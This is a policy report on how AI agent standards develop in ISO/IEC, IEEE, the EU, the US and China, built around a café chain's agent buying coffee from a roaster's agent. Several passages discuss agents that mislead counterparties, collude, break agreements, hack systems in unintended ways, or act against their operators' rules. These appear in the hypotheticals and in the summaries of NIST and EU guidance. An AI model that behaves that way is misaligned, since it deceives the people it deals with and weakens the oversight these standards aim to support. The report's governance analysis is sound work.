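The AI committee is SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1 that first met in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 participating members, 26 observing members and more than 800 experts. SC 42 had by then published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way, on subjects such as data quality, bias, testing and the reporting of AI incidents.

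The plan mentions agents only as ideas for future work. The working group on data lists data management for agents among its topics for the next 12 months, and the group on applications hopes to identify possible agent projects within 36 months. If that group found a project in late 2028 and put it on the 36-month track, the standard would appear in late 2031. The parent committee's highlights from its May 2026 meeting cover the metaverse and energy-saving software but not agents (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). That summer, however, the committee started a survey on future work, in which national members could raise the subject.

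Several projects in ISO and IEC deal with parts of the problem:

- SC 42 is writing ISO/IEC 24970, on how AI systems log events. A shared log format would help someone who later has to establish what an agent promised.
- SC 42 also has a working draft of ISO/IEC 25880, on how organisations should combine people and AI systems in teams. It does not address how one firm's agent treats another's.
- The committee for connected devices has a project called "Behavioural and policy interoperability", which ISO/IEC (2024) registered in August 2024. Its title is the closest to the subject of cooperation standards, but it covers the internet of things, such as sensors and household appliances.
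- The blockchain committee proposed ISO 26983, a governance framework for "managing agent trustworthiness". Voting opened on 7 August 2026 and was due to close on 30 October. The title does not specify AI agents.
- The June 2026 list from ISO (2026) includes a proposal for registering AI models and an approved project on who can vouch for identities in decentralised systems. Both could support agent IDs.

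None of these would prohibit the roaster's agent from bluffing. ISO 26983 might come closest if members approve it and it does concern AI agents, but on the 36-month track it would not be published until about the end of 2029.

### IEEE's agent projects

IEEE has been more willing to start work on agents. It also has some history with the subject, since FIPA, which tried to define agents' messages by their beliefs, became an IEEE committee in 2005. Its current projects include:

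- P3394, IEEE's *Standard for Large Language Model Agent Interface*, on how agents, applications and people communicate. In March 2025 Padget (2025), a participant, wrote that the group had been at work for about a year and was developing a reference version.
- P3428, IEEE's *Standard for Large Language Model Agents for AI-powered Education* (2023), which includes a protocol for messages between agents. IEEE authorised it in December 2023, and it had not reached the draft stage by June 2025.
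- P3709, IEEE's *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a general framework authorised in September 2025.
- P3931, on agent descriptions and registries, which IEEE (2026) authorised in March 2026.
- P3971, IEEE's *Standard for Interoperability Specification for Scientific Intelligent Agent Systems* (2026), for agents and equipment in laboratories, authorised on the same day as P3931.
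- P3945.2, in which IEEE covers how industrial agents reach tools and data, a task that MCP already performs in other settings.

IEEE lists all six as active projects, not published standards. P3931 matters most for agents from different developers. It covers how registries stay consistent with one another, how to detect false or malicious descriptions, and how to test products from different makers together. The chain's agent could use such a registry to find the roaster's agent. But P3931 excludes identity frameworks, trust scores, governance policies and the vocabulary of particular trades, so it would not settle whether the roaster is honest or whether "18" means bags or crates.

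These projects also overlap with A2A, whose Agent Card already describes an agent's skills. A working group can have a fair procedure and still spend years on a draft that developers ignore, as the W3C did with XHTML 2. IEEE would make adoption more likely by building on A2A's card instead of defining another one.

### How A2A could become an ISO/IEC standard

JTC 1 can also adopt a specification that someone else has written. An organisation first applies for recognition as a submitter, then sends in the specification with a report that explains, among other things, how it reached agreement on the text, who holds relevant patents and who will maintain the standard. The text skips the early stages and goes straight to a vote of the national members, under the same thresholds as an ordinary enquiry. Microsoft's OOXML document format went through a related fast track, and the vote was bitterly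 disputed.

SPDX, a format for listing the components and licences in a piece of software, took the submission route. Companies had worked on it within the Linux Foundation for about ten years when the Joint Development Foundation, an affiliate, submitted version 2.2.1, which ISO and IEC published as ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. The project released version 2.3 in 2022 and version 3.0 in 2024, while the ISO edition still contained version 2.2.1. A government that required the ISO edition in a contract during those years would have been requiring an older version than the project's latest.

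A2A could take the same route, because it also belongs to a Linux Foundation project and an affiliate of the foundation has already been through the process. Its maintainers would have to choose a version they were willing to leave unchanged for years, which is difficult for such a new protocol. They would also have to get contributors to make patent commitments that satisfy ISO and IEC, and agree on who would revise the text after adoption. At least two thirds of the voting P-members would then have to approve it.

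Adopting A2A would give governments a formal standard to cite when they buy agents. That standard would have less legitimacy than one that countries had drafted together, because national members would mostly be accepting or rejecting a finished design. A2A would also still have no rules on conduct unless its maintainers added something like a commitment record before submitting it.

### What an auditor could check

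ISO and IEC publish several types of standard, and an auditor looks for different evidence under each. A product standard sets requirements for the product, for example that every order an agent sends must state its unit. A process standard describes how to carry out a task, such as testing an agent before release. A management-system standard covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility, checks its own work and corrects mistakes.

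ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, and private certification bodies audit companies against it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those bodies. ISO/IEC JTC 1 describes it as a way to make their audits consistent and credible, and says product certification schemes can also use it. SC 42 and ISO's committee on conformity assessment have a joint group working on schemes for AI systems.

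Suppose the roaster adopts a policy that its agent must never claim stock the roaster does not have. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor could check that someone is responsible for the policy, that the firm looks for breaches and that it acts on those it finds. The roaster could pass even if its agent still made false claims occasionally, because the certificate covers the firm's management, not each statement its agent makes. The roaster also normally chooses and pays the certification body, which gives that body a reason to keep the roaster as a customer.

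A product standard could instead require the agent to attach a signed stock record to every claim about stock, and a test program can check that the record is attached. A process standard could require the roaster to compare a random sample of those records with deliveries and warehouse counts, and an auditor could repeat the comparison. If the agent made false claims in 2% of deals, a random sample of 100 deals would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>) of including at least one such deal. A sample of 20 would have about a 33% chance. Both figures assume that the log is complete and that the auditor recognises every false claim.

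The commitments best suited to certification are therefore those that leave evidence outside the agent, such as delivering what it promised or obtaining approval before it exceeds a limit. Certification would rely mainly on product and process requirements, and a management system would help keep them in place. A company's policy could include a broad duty such as "do not mislead", but an auditor would have trouble determining whether the agent had fulfilled it.

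### Why governments care

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives some voluntary standards legal weight. When WTO members regulate a product, they must base their rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the rules' purpose. Rules that follow such a standard are presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other members can try to prove otherwise. A country that gets its preferred design into an international standard can thus make it harder for other countries to keep that design out of their markets.

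The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count. In 2000, the WTO committee responsible for it adopted six principles for developing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. ISO and IEC refer to these principles in the front matter of their standards, for example in a draft amendment from ISO/IEC (2025). The United States has long argued that any body that follows the principles can qualify, which would help IEEE and the IETF. European Union law, however, reserves the term "international standard" for ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union.

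In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body found that an agreement on dolphin-safe tuna fishing had not produced an international standard, partly because countries could join only by invitation. The same objection would apply even more clearly to a rule written by the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

The agreement covers goods, so its effect on AI agents is uncertain. An agent that a foreign company runs on its own servers looks more like a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has weaker provisions on standards. Governments may still want influence in SC 42, because their laws and purchasing rules can refer to its work and the European Union can adopt ISO and IEC texts as European standards.

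### Whether national votes make a standard legitimate

The argument for national voting is that every country can have a say, including those with no large AI developer. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, a third of SC 42's members are developing countries. A national body is also easier to reach than an international committee. When SC 42 drafted an amendment on generative AI, the Slovenian standards body opened it to public comment for about two months (SIST, 2025). A café owner in Ljubljana could have commented without following an engineering mailing list for years.

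How much this justifies depends on who represents each country. Companies can afford to send experts to national committees, while small businesses and consumer groups often cannot. SC 42's business plan lists each officer's national body but not their employer, so it doesn't show how many work for AI companies. ISO's August list does show that people from industry can hold administrative posts, since the contact for its committee on coalbed methane has an address at PetroChina. Committee managers are supposed to be neutral, and one such address doesn't prove bias. But a country's vote may still mainly represent the companies that helped prepare it. ISO lists Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among the organisations that work with SC 42, but such organisations have no vote.

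Price is another obstacle. One shop lists the PDF of ISO/IEC (2022), SC 42's standard on AI terminology, at €76.23. The committee supported a request in 2023 to make that text free, and JTC 1 renewed a group on free access to its standards the following year (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). A large developer will hardly notice the cost, but a café chain that needs several standards to understand a contract might, and its customers are unlikely to buy any. Sales help fund the system, so free texts would need money from elsewhere, perhaps from governments or larger fees.

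The amendment on generative AI also shows how slow revision can be. ISO/IEC (2023) registered the project in October 2023, and the Slovenian comment period on the 12-page draft closed in November 2025. Between those dates, Google launched A2A and handed it to the Linux Foundation. Such a delay does more harm when the text to be revised is a rule of conduct that dishonest agents have learned to get around than when it is a definition.

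A committee could reduce the problem by putting the duty and the tests in separate documents. The standard would require an agent to record each order it accepts and who may release it from that promise. The tests for catching false records would go into a technical specification, a type of ISO document that members can approve with fewer votes and replace sooner. The chain and the roaster could then rely on the same duty for years while auditors updated the tests.

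## European harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission requested to support a law and later accepted. If a product follows one, authorities presume under European Union law that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption gives companies a strong reason to adopt the standard, and neither ISO nor IEEE can grant it. But it applies only to requirements already in the law, and the EU's AI Act contains almost nothing on how agents should treat one another.

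### From a legal requirement to a presumption

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk AI systems, which include systems that sort job applications, assess credit or serve as safety components in medical devices. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

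1. **Legal requirement.** Article 17 of the Act, for example, requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring it.
2. **Request.** The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write a standard.
3. **Drafting.** Experts in their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, write the text. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote, and outsiders can comment during a public enquiry.
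4. **Assessment.** The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and with its own request.
5. **Citation.** If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
6. **Presumption of conformity.** From then on, authorities presume that a developer who follows the standard complies with the requirement.

Following the standard is voluntary, but a developer that takes another route has to show that it meets the requirements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* grants the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". For example, a developer that follows a standard on quality management is presumed to comply with Article 17, but still has to show that its system is accurate enough for Article 15.

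### Common specifications and codes of practice

The Commission can write the technical rules itself if it has requested a standard without success, for instance because CEN and CENELEC refused, missed the deadline or did not adequately address fundamental rights. Article 41 calls these rules common specifications (SpringLex, *Article 41 Common specifications*, 2024). They create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, and a developer who departs from them must justify that its alternative is at least equivalent. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to use this power but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

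Article 56 provides for codes of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models that others build products on. Independent experts began drafting the first code in September 2024 and published it on 10 July 2025. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

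The code took about nine months, much less than the standards, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. Signatories may use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The duties behind the code are still binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports.

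### What the Act and the code require between agents

Some of the Act's provisions are relevant to negotiations between agents, although it was not written with them in mind. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Annex IV requires their developers to document how they interact with other AI systems. Article 50 requires developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not require the café chain's agent to be told that the roaster's agent is one.

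The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 mention agents more directly. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, they treat agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose as a single system. A bank could not avoid the rules by splitting a credit decision among five agents so that none decides alone. However, the guidelines cover which systems are high-risk and do not set duties between agents.

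The code of practice comes closest to addressing cooperation between AI agents. Its safety and security chapter lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk. Signatories with the most advanced models have to consider these tendencies when they analyse systemic risks. This could lead a developer to test whether its model colludes, but a false claim about 18 bags of coffee is far too small to count as a systemic risk. Other parts of the code concern a developer's internal organisation. Commitment 8, the subject of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), covers who within the company is responsible for managing systemic risk.

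### A standard on keeping agreements

If CEN and CENELEC published a standard requiring an agent to log and honour every agreement it makes with another agent, following it could not give the roaster a presumption of conformity for the coffee order. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, and buying and selling coffee is not on the Act's list of high-risk purposes. The requirements for high-risk systems, which the presumption would cover, therefore do not apply to either agent.

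The EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. An employer's screening agent might agree with an applicant's agent to wait until Friday for a missing certificate, then reject the applicant on Wednesday because the certificate is missing. A rule requiring agents to log such agreements could build on Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor how they operate. The log would help show why the employer's agent rejected the applicant.

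The rule on honouring agreements is harder to place:

- Article 9 requires developers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It could matter if the agent broke its agreements mainly with applicants of one ethnic group, but the developer's duty would then be to reduce discrimination, not to make the agent keep every promise.
- Article 15 could apply if a fault had erased the agreement from the agent's memory. It would not help if the agent remembered the agreement and dropped it because a stronger applicant had appeared.
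- Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. A standard under it might specify tests for collusion, but it could not turn an ordinary broken promise into a systemic risk.

No article therefore supports a general duty to honour agreements. Article 40 allows the Commission to cite parts of a standard, so the Commission could cite the logging rule and leave out the rule on honouring agreements. CEN and CENELEC could still publish both rules, and the employer or the café chain could write them into a contract, but only the logging rule would help a developer show compliance with the Act. To give the second rule the same effect, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would first have to put a duty to honour agreements into law.

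Even then, the rule might fail the Commission's assessment. The checklist calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The logging rule could meet both conditions, but a test of promise-keeping would be less conclusive because each model's behaviour varied so much between games in the experiments by Shi and colleagues.

### Late standards and postponed duties

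The standards are far behind schedule, and the EU has postponed the duties they were meant to support.

| Milestone | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC deliver the standards | April 2025 | August 2026, later projected for the second half of 2026 |
| Duties begin for the listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

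A presentation published by the Council of the EU gives the delivery dates, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives both sets of dates for the duties. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC agreed in October 2025 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The two bodies were then aiming for the last quarter of 2026.

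EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, 41 months after the Commission's first request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), published on 2 December, describes it as the first harmonised standard under the Act, and it appears to be the only one cited so far. A list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, shows 35 more documents in development at JTC 21, not all of which will become harmonised standards.

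EN 18286 covers how a company runs its development process, so the only presumption of conformity now available gives little indication of how any agent behaves. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard on AI management, for the same purpose, but decided against it because its overall objective and concept of risk differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk in relation to an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people. The decision protects the Act's purpose, but a developer certified under the ISO standard must now follow a second standard if it wants the European presumption. Similar differences between standards for agents would add to fragmentation.

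The European Union made the postponement through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment gives the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment as reasons. It also calls for new standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws at the same time, which gives the standards bodies more work.

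The Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. This prevents a slow committee from delaying the law indefinitely, but developers may have to comply in December 2027 without the standards they were expecting. Standards for agents could face similar delays, both when they are first drafted and when they are revised. A standard on keeping agreements would also have to wait for legislators to write a legal requirement, which JTC 21 already had when it began.

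### Two judgments on standards as law

In *James Elliott*, decided on 27 October 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard for crushed stone was part of EU law, so the court could interpret it. The court relied on the standard's legal effects and on the Commission's control over the process that produced it. James Elliott Construction had bought the stone for a building in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building's floors and ceilings cracked. The builder sued its supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court referred questions about the standard to the Court of Justice.

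In the same judgment, the court held that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was of merchantable quality under national sales law. Similarly, if the roaster's agent followed a harmonised standard but the roaster delivered 12 bags instead of 18, the chain could still sue for breach of contract, and compliance with the standard would not by itself be a defence.

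In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, including copyright. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to read the law that affects them. The ruling helps a café owner who wants to know what a cited standard requires but would find it expensive to buy.

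The Commission applies the ruling only to standards it has cited in the Official Journal. In its view, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect, so the public has no equivalent right to see them. Someone can therefore demand the final text of EN 18286 but may not be able to find out why the committee rejected a stricter version. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to address the lack of transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026).

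### Who makes the value judgments

The European Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, about secrecy and the influence of large companies in the committee. But even a balanced committee would still face another objection. *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that CEN and CENELEC have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights, as well as technical decisions. For example, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If a recruiting system wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants under 50 and 6% of those over 50, an engineer can measure the difference, but whether it is acceptable is a political and moral question.

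The Commission replies that public authorities keep control before, during and after drafting. It chooses what to request, and seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and the way the standards fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard. If it does cite one, Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Under *James Elliott*, the Court of Justice can also interpret the standard.

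These powers are substantial, but they mostly allow public authorities to check whether a standard satisfies the law. The Commission acknowledges that it cannot interfere with the technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements and the committee followed the proper procedure. Where the law only requires something "appropriate", a strict threshold and a lenient one might both pass. Refusing a standard also causes more delay, which gives the Commission a reason not to insist on a better text. Courts can step in only after someone brings a case, often years after the committee made its choice.

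The objection is therefore strongest when legislators leave the main question open. If the EU adopted a duty for agents to "deal fairly" with each other, JTC 21 would have to decide whether a seller's agent may bluff about its stock or invent a rival buyer. Parliament and the Council could avoid this by settling those questions in the law. The committee would then decide matters closer to its expertise, such as what a log must contain and how many deals an auditor must sample.

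## Government-led agent standards in the United States and China

The United States and China both started government work on agent standards before passing any law on how agents should treat one another. The US government invites companies to write the standards and also publishes voluntary guidance. In China, ministries direct the work, a state institute organises the drafting, and the authorities can later turn guidance into a legal requirement. Both countries have so far given much more detail on how to identify an agent than on its obligations to other agents.

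### The American initiative

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes technical guidance but does not regulate companies. On 17 February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a programme on agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars:

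- helping industry to develop agent standards, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source protocols that their own communities develop and maintain
- research on the security and identity of agents

The first pillar has two aims that can conflict. A message format is most useful if agents everywhere adopt it, but the announcement also lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as a goal. Foreign developers might wonder how the initiative would treat a better design from abroad.

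CAISI had already asked the public about agent security in January. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* says the topics included threats to agents, ways to assess their security, and whether operators can monitor or restrict an agent's environment. The Frontier Model Forum was among the respondents. A second NIST unit took comments until 2 April on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation. CAISI also planned listening sessions from April on what keeps schools, hospitals and financial firms from using AI. Its acting director, Austin Marin, suggested that a hospital might hold back because it cannot check how agents handle personal data, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These consultations were mainly about security, permissions and adoption, and much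 less about how one company's agent should treat another's.

### What NIST has published since

The most relevant result is a set of ten design tenets for agent identity that NIST posted on its blog on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that more than 600 responses to the concept paper helped shape them. Under the tenets, each agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should step in when the stakes are higher. A log that the agent cannot alter should record its actions. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, because in NIST's view "guardrails alone are insufficient".

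That separation would help a buyer who lowers an agent's spending limit during a negotiation. If a separate program checks the current limit whenever the agent tries to close a deal, it will block any purchase above that limit, even if the agent is working from a different one. The seller's agent can't get around the check by persuading the buyer's agent to overspend, but it can still make false claims about its stock, because making a claim requires no special permission.

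NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet satisfy every tenet. It plans to demonstrate them with commercial products and then publish a practice guide with example designs.

NIST has also worked on AI incidents. More than 400 people took part in a workshop in May. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the plans that followed, including updated guidance on responding to incidents and a review of how organisations should log what AI systems do. The review could be useful for agreements between agents. For example, if NIST specified what evidence a log should preserve, the café chain and the roaster could write that into their contract.

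In October, NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices address agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' rules. The recommended steps include stopping the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before the agents resume work, and notifying the government. The guidance concerns an agent's behaviour toward its operator, so it would not cover an agent that misleads the café chain on the roaster's orders, because that agent has not broken its operator's rules.

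CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a September executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Its 24 November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), is about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. Nine months after its launch, the agent initiative had produced principles, practices and plans, but apparently no finished standard for how agents exchange messages or behave toward each other.

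### What "industry-led" means in practice

Three days after the launch, Marin appeared on a panel in India with representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Three of the companies presented their own protocols, including MCP and A2A. The companies write and maintain the protocols, while NIST brings people together, looks for gaps and publishes voluntary guidance.

Marin compared this to brake lights, which he said are red because the industry agreed on the colour with NIST's help, not because the government required it. US vehicle safety rules do require red brake lights, which weakens the example. Choosing a colour is also more like agreeing on a message format than promising not to bluff.

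Voluntary guidance can also become hard to refuse. The law firm Pillsbury advised financial institutions to take part early, before the standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions. A bank supervisor could ask why a bank's agents lack revocable credentials, or a federal agency could require such credentials when it buys software.

Large companies also have access to the government that others lack. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading firms met officials at the White House to discuss the regulation of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy. NIST's consultations were open to anyone, so the complaint applies less to its work on agents than to the White House's dealings with the largest developers.

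### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

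The accord is voluntary and fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the controls work, to bring in an independent auditor, and to appoint an independent board committee that receives reports from both the team and the auditor. Most of these commitments concern how each company manages itself, much like the Frontier Model Forum's conditions of membership.

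One clause does cover conduct toward outsiders. Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies will ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This would cover a roaster's agent that broke into the café chain's computers on its own initiative to find the highest price the chain would pay. It is less clear whether it covers a break-in that the roaster ordered, because "unintended" could refer to the developer's intentions or the user's. The clause does not cover bluffing about stock.

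The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different tests. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. These meetings could eventually produce rules on agents' conduct, though Crowell & Moring warns that they may raise antitrust concerns. If a company broke its public promise, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the promise as a deceptive business practice. The accord itself contains no penalty and says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

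### China's opinions and the seven-part series

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued implementation opinions on the "standardized application and innovative development" of AI agents. *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026) names the three as the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Such opinions set policy for officials and industry but are not statutes. The May opinions called for putting key national standards into practice, including one for connecting agents.

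Work on that standard was already well advanced. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026) traces it to an initiative that the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) and more than 80 other organisations launched at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2025. In December 2025, a first group of organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, received approval to test the protocol. The authorities had approved the series, GB/Z 185-2026, by early June 2026, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) presented it to the press on 26 June.

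The series has seven parts. The right-hand column shows how each might apply to the coffee order.

| Part | What it specifies | Use in the coffee order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General architecture | The overall system and its divisions | Shows which services the two firms' agents need |
| 2. Identity code | How to encode, assign and manage codes | Gives the roaster's agent a unique code |
| 3. Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication | Lets the chain's agent check whom it is dealing with |
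| 4. Agent description | How to describe an agent's abilities and keep the description current | Tells buyers that the agent sells coffee |
| 5. Agent discovery | How agents find one another | Lets the chain's agent find the roaster's |
| 6. Agent interaction | Exchanges between two agents, in groups, or both | Carries the negotiation |
| 7. Tool invocation | Processes and data formats for using outside tools | Lets the roaster's agent look up its stock |

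Parts 4 and 6 of the Chinese series largely overlap with A2A, and Part 7 overlaps with MCP. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026) finds that both protocols lack international consensus and don't fully meet the industry's needs. The series introduces its own Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP), according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies. The series differs most from A2A and MCP in how it handles identity, because it provides for organisations that issue codes to agents. Reid and colleagues had found no widely trusted issuer willing to do this.

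CESI, which belongs to the ministry, led the drafting. The ministry says more than 70 companies took part. 马 counts more than 30 organisations and names Huawei, Tsinghua University and a software company in the Inspur group. 马 also counts eight documents, though the article lists seven subjects and the other sources list seven parts. The Inspur company told 马 that it had turned its experience of designing and securing agents into clauses of the standard. Companies therefore supply much of the expertise in both countries, but in China ministries decide that a standard should exist, choose an institute to organise the work, and can make the result compulsory.

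### How one agent finds and calls another

Under the Chinese series, as the ministry explains it, the café chain and the roaster would go through these steps:

1. The roaster applies to a registration service provider, which verifies its agent.
2. The provider creates an account, assigns the agent a unique code and issues its credentials. The chain does the same for its own agent.
3. The roaster registers and publishes a description of what its agent can do.
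4. The chain's agent uses a discovery service to look for a coffee seller and finds the roaster's agent.
5. Each agent authenticates the other before they exchange anything else, and the system checks what each has permission to do.
6. The agents negotiate, either directly or in a group with other agents, and call outside tools when they need them.

The architecture divides this work among five "domains". Users start tasks and receive results in the first, and agents operate in the second. The third provides identity services, the fourth handles descriptions, discovery and message routing, and the fifth gives access to tools and other resources.

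A provider can later suspend, restore or revoke an agent's registration. This could make it harder for a dishonest seller to return under a new name, but giving each agent a unique code does not stop one company from registering many agents. To keep such a seller out, the provider would also have to link every code to its owner and refuse new codes to owners with a bad record. The ministry does not say whether breaking an agreement would be grounds for revocation. A valid code does not show whether the agent's claims are true.

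### From guidance to legal requirements

China labels its mandatory national standards GB, its recommended ones GB/T and its guidance documents GB/Z. GB/Z 185-2026 is therefore not legally binding. However, SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* warns foreign companies not to dismiss guidance documents, because the authorities increasingly use them as steps toward formal standards, which may later affect access to the Chinese market.

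The identity code may be the first part to become mandatory. SESEC reports that SAC plans to make it mandatory after recruiting organisations to test it and collecting enough feedback. Ma (2026) describes the same plan in *The Agent's Architecture*, an investor's newsletter, citing the June press conference and Chinese newspapers. However, the ministry's explanation of 15 July does not mention the plan. In a notice dated 27 June, the day after the press conference, SAC approved work on 29 mandatory standards, but the identity code is not among them (国家标准委, 2026). The plan is therefore best treated as an announced intention without a published timetable.

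The first item in that notice is a different mandatory standard, on basic safety requirements for agent applications. The Cyberspace Administration oversees it, and the telecommunications company China Mobile, CESI and the national centre for computer emergencies are drafting it. They have 18 months, so the standard would be due by the end of December 2027. The Chinese title uses a word that can mean either "safety" or "security", and the official English title uses "security". This suggests that the standard will cover attacks and data more than honest dealing, though the notice doesn't set out any requirements.

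A mandatory standard would have much stronger effects than the present series, because China's Standardization Law prohibits companies from selling, importing or providing products and services that do not meet mandatory standards. SESEC expects that if the identity code became mandatory, agents might need one to operate legally in China.

Rules on agreements between agents are more likely to come from a different project. SESEC reports that experts reviewing the series on 2 June also discussed rules for trading by agents, ways to establish trust, and ways to grade agents' abilities. SAC intends to move ahead with standards on auditing and trading but hasn't made clear whether they will be mandatory. A trading standard would be the natural place for rules on when a buyer's agent may cancel an order or whether a seller's agent may invent a rival bidder.

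### Dates, force and foreign firms

| | NIST initiative | White House accord | GB/Z 185-2026 | China's planned security standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a text | Eight months from launch to the identity tenets, with a practice guide to follow | Text released with the signing | Less than a year from the 2025 initiative | 18 months allowed, to December 2027 |
| Legal force | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary promise | Guidance, with a reported plan to make the code mandatory | Mandatory once in force |
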